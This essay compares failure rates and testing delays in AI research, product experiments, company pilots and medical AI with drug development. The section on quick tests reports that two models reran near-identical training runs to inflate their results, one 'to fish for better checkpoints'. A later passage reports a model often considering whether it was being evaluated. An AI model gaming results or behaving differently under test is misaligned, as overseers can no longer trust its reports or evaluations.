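The main recent studies don't measure what share of AI research ideas work, though that would be useful to know. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments by giving each model eight open-ended research tasks, with a separate AI agent writing the code and running the experiments. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one GPU over five days. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

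These results measure how much progress a model makes for a given amount of computing, but not how many of its ideas fail. The closest figure is the share of attempts that were still improving late in the run. With Claude Fable 5.1, 43% of attempts found a better solution after the first 30 hours of GPU time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. The other 57% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts gained nothing from the last ten hours.

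Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify the originality of 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most used known methods or combinations of them, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' solutions did either, and 40 hours may be too short for inventing a method to be worthwhile, so this result shouldn't be read as a 100% failure rate for invention.

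Their transcripts suggest that combining training runs in one experiment and stopping failed experiments early could shorten the search. The human experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs but rarely stopped early except for software faults. In the example of two-week tests, a team that could recognise each failure halfway through and stop would wait 11 weeks on average instead of 20.

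The other way is to predict which experiments will fail and skip them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between a crude guess that repeats the previous score and the best prediction random variation allows. Better predictions raise the pass rate of the experiments researchers do run, much as a better laboratory test does for drugs.

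All eight tasks had a reliable score that took less than ten minutes to calculate. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the two models tested were roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Without the scoring method, the models had to build their own tests, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

### When a quick test gives the wrong answer

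Repeating a test also makes it easier to pass by luck. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

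Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good, and both acknowledged this effect in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests.

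A good idea can also fail in testing because it was implemented badly. Newer models had probably seen the published method during training, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The method had worked for its inventors, so the fault was probably in the implementation. Anyone who saw only those experiments might have rejected the method, just as drug companies may have rejected good ideas after a single failed trial.

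*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished paper's authors graded both results and rejected them.

With Owen and Bye's task, that makes three research problems, far too few to estimate a failure rate. But in all three, people had to work out whether the agents had succeeded. When that takes a week, an experiment that runs overnight has a retry time of about a week, unless the next experiment starts before people have finished checking the last one.

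### How often new models appear

A developer that releases a new model every two weeks may take longer than two weeks to develop each one. As in the Paul model of drug research, the rate of launches depends on how many projects are under way as well as on how long each takes. If each model took six months and none failed, the developer would need 13 in development at once.

Frequent releases mainly help when a fix is already available. A developer that finds a fault in one model may be able to correct it in the next, two weeks later. But if the correction needs a new method or a long training run, the next several releases will have the same fault.

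Outsiders do not know what share of models fail at this stage, because companies rarely announce training runs they abandoned. A list of released models therefore leaves out the failures, as a list of approved drugs does.

### Changes to online products

The best failure rates for quick tests come from websites. In a controlled experiment, often called an A/B test, a company shows the new version of a product to some users and the old version to others, chosen at random. Such tests commonly run for one or two weeks. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected the share of experiments that succeeded at several companies:

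| Where the experiments ran | Share that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 33% | 3 |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | About 15% | 7 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | About 10% | 10 |
| Airbnb's search team | About 8% | 12 to 13 |

Many of these success rates are as low as those for drugs, although the companies were testing changes to products they knew well. Low success rates may be a sign of a mature product, whose makers have already found the easy improvements. A failed experiment also leaves users with a product that still works, whereas a failed drug may leave patients with no treatment.

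The companies avoid most of the delay by running many tests at the same time. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reported that Bing was running more than 200 experiments at once. If 15% succeed and each takes two weeks, 200 simultaneous experiments produce about 15 successes a week.

Some improvements arrive late for reasons unrelated to failure. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Microsoft employee's suggestion for changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and it went untested for more than six months until an engineer decided to try it. The test, which took far less time than the delay, showed that the change raised revenue by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

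Low success rates also mean luck accounts for more of the apparent successes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if 10% of ideas work, about 22% of the apparent successes will be false. The calculation assumes that a test detects 80% of real improvements and passes 2.5% of useless changes. As with drugs, one solution is to run a second test.

With those assumptions, repeating every winning test would cut the share of false winners from 22% to under 1%. A team that tested one idea at a time would wait nine weeks longer on average for its first real improvement (34 weeks instead of 25), partly because the second test would also reject some good ideas. By comparison, a second Phase III trial can add almost four years.

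A/B tests work well because companies can measure clicks and purchases within days. Many of the changes in these records had nothing to do with AI, and a two-week test can't show whether people still benefit a year later. The rates therefore indicate how often a sensible product idea fails, but not how long a new AI capability takes to become reliable.

### Surveys of failed company projects

Companies that try AI in their own work seem to fail far more often than they succeed, judging by three widely quoted figures. Each measures something different:

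| Source | Sample | What the figure means | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's NANDA project, 2025 | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed and over 300 public projects reviewed | Organisations without a measurable return | 95% |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025 | About 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe | Trial projects that the average organisation scrapped before full use | 46% |
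| RAND, 2024 | Interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers | AI projects that fail, by estimates from elsewhere | Over 80% |

*The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reports that about 60% of all organisations had considered a specialised AI tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. One in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. Many people quote the remaining 95% as the share of pilots that fail, but most of those organisations never ran one. For general tools such as ChatGPT, about 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, a pass rate of 80%.

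Even the one-in-four figure is uncertain. The same report gives success rates of about 67% for tools developed with an outside partner and 33% for tools built in-house. Any average of those two rates would be at least 33%, so the figures must cover different projects or define success differently. The sample was also small, and the survey respondents came from industry conferences.

In S&P Global's survey, the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Projects may have become less successful, or companies may have started more speculative projects or become quicker to drop weak ones, as drug companies may have done in Phase I. If 46% of trial projects end before full use and the other 54% reach it, a company needs fewer than two attempts on average to get one project into full use.

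RAND's 80% figure is the weakest as a measurement. Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry didn't calculate it, but cite it as background in *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024). They interviewed people about why projects fail, and the reasons included choosing the wrong problem, lacking suitable data, lacking the systems to put a model into use, and asking AI to do something too difficult.

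None of the three papers tracked whether companies tried again after a failure, or how soon, so the failure rates alone can't show how much delay the failures caused.

### Whether an abandoned pilot delays anything

It is reasonable to treat pilots as a real funnel. *The GenAI Divide* reports that large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full use, while the fastest mid-sized ones took about 90 days. If each attempt takes nine months and one in four succeeds, a company that tries one tool at a time will wait an average of three years for a success. A failed pilot can also use up the budget and staff goodwill, so the next attempt may start much later or never.

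Repeated failures within one company are also likely to share a cause. If customer records are incomplete or in the wrong format, five different AI tools may all fail for that reason. RAND's interviews support this, since several of the problems raised in them would remain after a company changed suppliers.

However, the model is still available after a company ends its pilot. Other companies are testing it at the same time, and the company whose pilot failed can buy a product that worked elsewhere. *The GenAI Divide* found that employees at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only about 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. In some of those companies, people were presumably doing the task with AI while the official project failed.

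A company might also abandon a pilot because a newer model does the job without special software. The survey would count that as a failure, even though the company reached its goal sooner.

Which view is right depends on whether the delay is measured for society or for a single company. Abandoned pilots probably delay society little, because thousands of companies are trying similar things at the same time. If a company's own records or procedures are the problem, other companies' failures are irrelevant to it, and their successes may not help it much. Following the same companies for several years and recording each new attempt would show how common this problem is.

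### How far back a failure sends the developer

A low pass rate at every stage looks alarming when the rates are multiplied together, but the result means little unless each failure sends the developer back to the beginning. This example uses Bing's 15% for the product trial and the one-in-four rate for company pilots. The other rates, and all the lengths, are assumptions:

| Stage | Length | Share passing | Average time if only this stage repeats |
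|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiment | 1 week | 10% | 10 weeks |
| New model | 13 weeks | 50% | 26 weeks |
| Product trial | 2 weeks | 15% | 13 weeks |
| Company pilot | 26 weeks | 25% | 104 weeks |
| All four | 42 weeks | 0.19% | 153 weeks |

About one idea in 530 would get through all four stages without a failure. If every failure meant starting again with a new idea, the average wait would be about 26 years, according to the serial formula. If the developer could repeat just the failed stage, the wait would be slightly under three years.

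The shorter figure is usually more realistic for AI. A product change that users dislike doesn't damage the model behind it, so the team can try another change the following week, but drug developers can rarely repeat only the phase that failed. The longer figure applies when the pilot shows that the model itself makes too many mistakes, because the company then has to wait for a better model.

Company pilots take up more than two-thirds of the three years. Halving the length of a pilot would save a year, compared with five weeks for halving the length of a training experiment. Running four pilots at once would give a 68% chance of at least one success within six months, provided they didn't all depend on the same faulty records.

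## Applying the calculation to AI systems whose tests take years

The AI tests in the previous examples took between half an hour and nine months. An AI system needs much longer tests if its mistakes can seriously harm someone, if the harm or benefit appears slowly, and if a failed test is expensive to repeat. Medical AI often meets all three conditions. (Self-driving cars are another example, because serious crashes are too rare to count quickly.)

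Detecting rare harms requires large tests. If a tool seriously harms none of the first 500 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 patients with no cases. A hospital with 100 suitable patients a month would need two and a half years to see that many.

Tests are harder to shorten when the outcome itself takes years to appear. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) mentions QRISK3, a British tool that estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke over the next ten years. Checking its forecasts on new patients takes ten years. Developers can avoid that wait by using old records, where the outcome is already known, but old records can't show whether patients do better when doctors act on the forecast.

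### From a published model to routine use

Most medical AI research produces prediction models, which use a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will develop one. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that should follow. Developers first test the model on data similar to the data they built it from, and then on data from elsewhere (external validation). They then run it on current patients without doctors acting on its output (shadow testing). Next, a prospective trial measures whether using the model helps patients. If it does, hospitals adopt the model and keep checking it. Many commercial products also need a regulator's authorisation.

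Reviews have counted how many models or studies there are at most of these steps:

| Step | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Articles presenting a new model, up to 2024 | About 250,000 |
| External validation | Share of 10,462 algorithms with a reported validation | Under 1% |
| Randomised trial | Trials of clinical AI found by a 2024 review | 86 |
| FDA authorisation | AI-enabled devices, up to December 2025 | 1,357 |
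| Routine use | Models in use, described in articles from 2010 to 2023 | 56 |

The first figure is an estimate from *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025), based on a random sample of 10,660 articles. The estimate includes simple statistical formulas as well as machine learning. The count of authorised devices comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The figure of 56 models in use comes from *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025).

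Dividing 56 by 250,000 suggests that one published model in about 4,400 reaches patients, but the two numbers count different kinds of models. Saelmans and colleagues included only models that forecast a future outcome, and only if someone had published an article about using them. Many of the 250,000 were never serious attempts to reach patients, and Deng and colleagues write that many studies were never designed to go beyond tests on old data. A drug entering Phase I is more like a model that a hospital has agreed to try than one that has only been published. Arshi and colleagues have published a plan to follow models from publication into practice, which should give a better figure.

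For intensive care alone, *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* estimates that fewer than 10% of AI models reach clinical use. That is close to the rate for drugs, but many of the models that never reached clinical use had not failed a trial, because most had been tested only on a single hospital's old records.

The counts also don't shrink at every step, as they would for drugs, because a missing result in medical AI usually means that nobody ran the test. There are 1,357 authorised devices but only 86 randomised trials, so most devices must have skipped that step. Of the 56 models in routine use, only 27% had been externally validated.

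### Why most models go no further

External validation is one of the cheaper steps, since it needs only another hospital's records. The figure of under 1% is probably too low, because it depends on what earlier reviews recorded. Arshi and colleagues found external validation in 14 of the 109 articles they examined closely, or 13%. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* found that about 10% of 579 models were externally validated in the paper that presented them. An older study that Arshi and colleagues cite found that models had a 16% chance of external validation within five years.

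Perhaps one in every six to ten models gets a second test, which might take months. The delay comes from a lack of interest or incentive, so faster tests wouldn't remove it. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* adds that good validation standards already exist, but journals and others rarely enforce them.

An accurate model can still be useless in practice. Si and colleagues describe CanRisk, which predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Family doctors reported that its online form took longer to fill in than a typical appointment lasts. Accurately predicting psychosis might also prevent little illness, because doctors have few effective ways to prevent it.

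### A sepsis model that failed in hospitals

Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, developed a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported a score of 0.63 for patients at their own hospital.

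More than half of US hospitals had deployed the model, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a hospital would get alerts for 180 of every 1,000 patients. About 23 of those 180 would have sepsis, and the model would miss another 47 patients who had it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain part of the problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of the sepsis model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input improves the model's score on old records because it helps identify patients with sepsis. On a ward, an alert based on it may come too late, because a doctor has already started treatment.

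A drug that performed this badly would probably have failed before going on sale. The sepsis model failed after hospitals had adopted it, so anyone measuring the time to the first adopted product would have stopped measuring too early.

Another tool, IBM's Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Its advice matched doctors' decisions 33% of the time in Denmark, and 12% of the time for stomach cancer in China. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool developed elsewhere will suit its patients, although these figures don't show whether the doctors or the software were right.

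### What Microsoft's simulated cases leave untested

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on 22 October alongside a paper in *Science*, reports one of the strongest recent results in medical AI. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. In each one, a doctor or AI system has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals information on request.

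MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 2025 version of the test denied doctors textbooks and help from colleagues. Giving doctors references partly addresses this objection. It raised their scores by 14 percentage points, but they still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO. These doctors were also generalists working alone. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), so the gap between MAI-DxO and the care these patients would really get is probably smaller.

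The result also leaves most of the later steps untested:

| Later step | What the simulation can't show |
|---|---|
| Use at other hospitals | Whether the system can cope with incomplete or badly organised records |
| Shadow testing | Whether it reaches the right diagnosis when patients give vague or mistaken answers |
| Prospective trial | Whether doctors make better decisions with it, and whether patients live longer or recover faster |
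| Authorisation | What a regulator would let it do, and with how much supervision |
| Routine use | Whether it stays accurate as patients and treatments change |

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but hasn't given a start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. The study should show how well MAI-DxO works with real patients' answers, but not whether using it improves their health.

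*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced a score of up to 85% on the journal cases almost 16 months before the *Science* paper. In that time the comparison with doctors became fairer and the emergency cases were a useful addition, but the evidence still came from simulations.

A different study in *Science* included real emergency cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 consistently did better than doctors, but advises using such models only for second opinions until prospective trials have tested them. OpenAI had released o1 in 2024, so the model was already out of date when the study appeared.

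### How much time software saves

A drug company usually has to start again after a failed trial. A developer of medical software can revise the product instead, but the new version may need another long trial.

Suppose a trial takes two years and each version of an AI system has a one-in-four chance of passing. The developer needs four trials on average, with three revisions between them. If each revision takes a month, the expected wait is just over eight years. If each took 31 months, the average for preclinical work on a drug, the wait would be almost 16 years. The shorter revisions nearly halve the wait, but the four trials still take eight years. Halving the length of each trial would save another four years.

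Hospitals seem to rarely update their models. Saelmans and colleagues found that only 13% of the models in use had been updated. Models can become less accurate as patients and treatments change, so some of the others may have got worse since their developers tested them.

But frequent revision can make trial results outdated. A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, so the results still apply to it. If a developer replaces the model inside a medical product every few months, a two-year trial will produce results for a version the developer no longer sells. The regulator then has to decide whether the new version is similar enough for the old results to apply or needs its own trial.

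Developers can also run many models on the same patients at once during a shadow test, at little extra cost, whereas a patient in a fair drug trial can't take ten experimental drugs for the same disease. But once doctors act on the models' output, a trial needs a separate group of patients for each model.

One general-purpose model can also serve many medical uses. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the MAI-DxO system improved the accuracy of existing models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. IT之家 reports that much of its ability came from the underlying models. A better general model can therefore improve many medical products, even if its developer didn't intend it for medicine. A fault in the model can also cause correlated failures across all those products. A successful trial in one use, such as reading scans, doesn't show that the model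 is safe in another, such as choosing drug doses.

### When low attrition means a weak test

A new drug normally needs at least one large trial showing that it benefits patients. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices, or 97%, used this route. Only six had reported a randomised trial.

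Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices to registered trials. Most of those trials measured accuracy, and only three had a main goal that directly concerned patients' health, such as survival. They found the registrations through links on the FDA's pages, so they may have missed trials that the pages didn't mention. Even if ten times as many devices had registered trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have none.

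The other devices haven't failed any tests. They may work well, and the FDA may have evidence that it doesn't publish. But the high number of authorisations is weak evidence of how many AI devices help patients.

An invented example shows how the strictness of a test changes the result. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 tools would help patients. A strict trial takes two years, passes 80% of the useful tools and 2.5% of the useless ones. A lenient check takes three months and passes 90% of both:

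| | Strict trial | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that pass, out of 100 | 26 | 90 |
| Attrition | 74% | 10% |
| Useful tools that pass | 24 | 27 |
| Useless tools that pass | 2 | 63 |
| Average wait for a useful tool to pass, testing one at a time | 8.3 years | 11 months |

The lenient check gets a useful tool to hospitals more than seven years sooner, which could save many lives. But it also passes more than two useless tools for each useful one. Hospitals have to find out which tools are useful by using them, often without keeping the records needed to tell.

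There is some evidence that weaker checks let through more bad devices. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 AI devices were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Recalls usually concern faults, though, so a tool that works as designed but helps nobody could stay on sale for years.

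Some devices need smaller trials than drugs do. Software that measures an organ on a scan carries less risk than software that chooses a treatment, especially if a doctor checks the result. Radiology accounts for 78% of the authorised devices, so the lack of trials may be a smaller problem than it appears from the total.

General-purpose AI models can also weaken a test by recognising that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

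The test concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not medical accuracy. The model considered that it might be in a test, but that doesn't prove it behaved differently as a result. Unlike a drug, though, a model could behave better when it suspects a test. If it does, its pass rate will overstate how well it behaves in use, and running the same test for longer won't correct the error.

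### Whether high-stakes uses keep AI's spread slow

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society, much as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, product development and adoption as separate processes. They think adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and developers can learn about some of these failures only from cautious use in the real world. Epic's sepsis model is one of their examples.

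Si and colleagues report that about 10,000 new medical prediction models are developed each year and that only a small fraction reach routine care or stay there. This is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because many of the developers never tried to get their models into hospitals.

The sepsis model is also a partial counterexample to the argument, because it spread to more than half of US hospitals despite the high stakes. Danger slows adoption only if a regulator, hospital or insurer insists on good evidence first. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that incentives often discourage waiting for that evidence, since investors reward authorisation more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for authorised devices without such proof. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most authorised devices do one narrow task and leave the decision to a doctor. Authorisation also doesn't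 show how often hospitals use a device.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that medical trials don't delay improvements in AI's capabilities or its use where mistakes matter less. Developers improve general-purpose models for programming, research and office work, and the same improvements can make the models better at diagnosis. On the day a new model comes out, a doctor can use it to draft a letter. The doctor can also ask it about a difficult case, and so use a general-purpose product for medicine without any trial. Good advice would then help patients years before a trial could have shown the benefit, but any harm from bad advice might go unrecorded.

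Better models can also shorten the wait for uses that require a trial. In the example with two-year trials, raising each version's chance of passing from 25% to 50% would cut the expected wait from about eight years to four. But even a model certain to pass would need a two-year trial. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that uses requiring a trial have a minimum wait, which better AI can't reduce unless it also shortens the trial or leads regulators to accept other evidence.

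Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of AI's effect will come from uses that require such a trial. An AI system that replaces a doctor's judgement about cancer treatment probably needs one, while a system that writes software for a drug company doesn't, even if the software helps the company find a cancer drug. The drug would still need its own trials.
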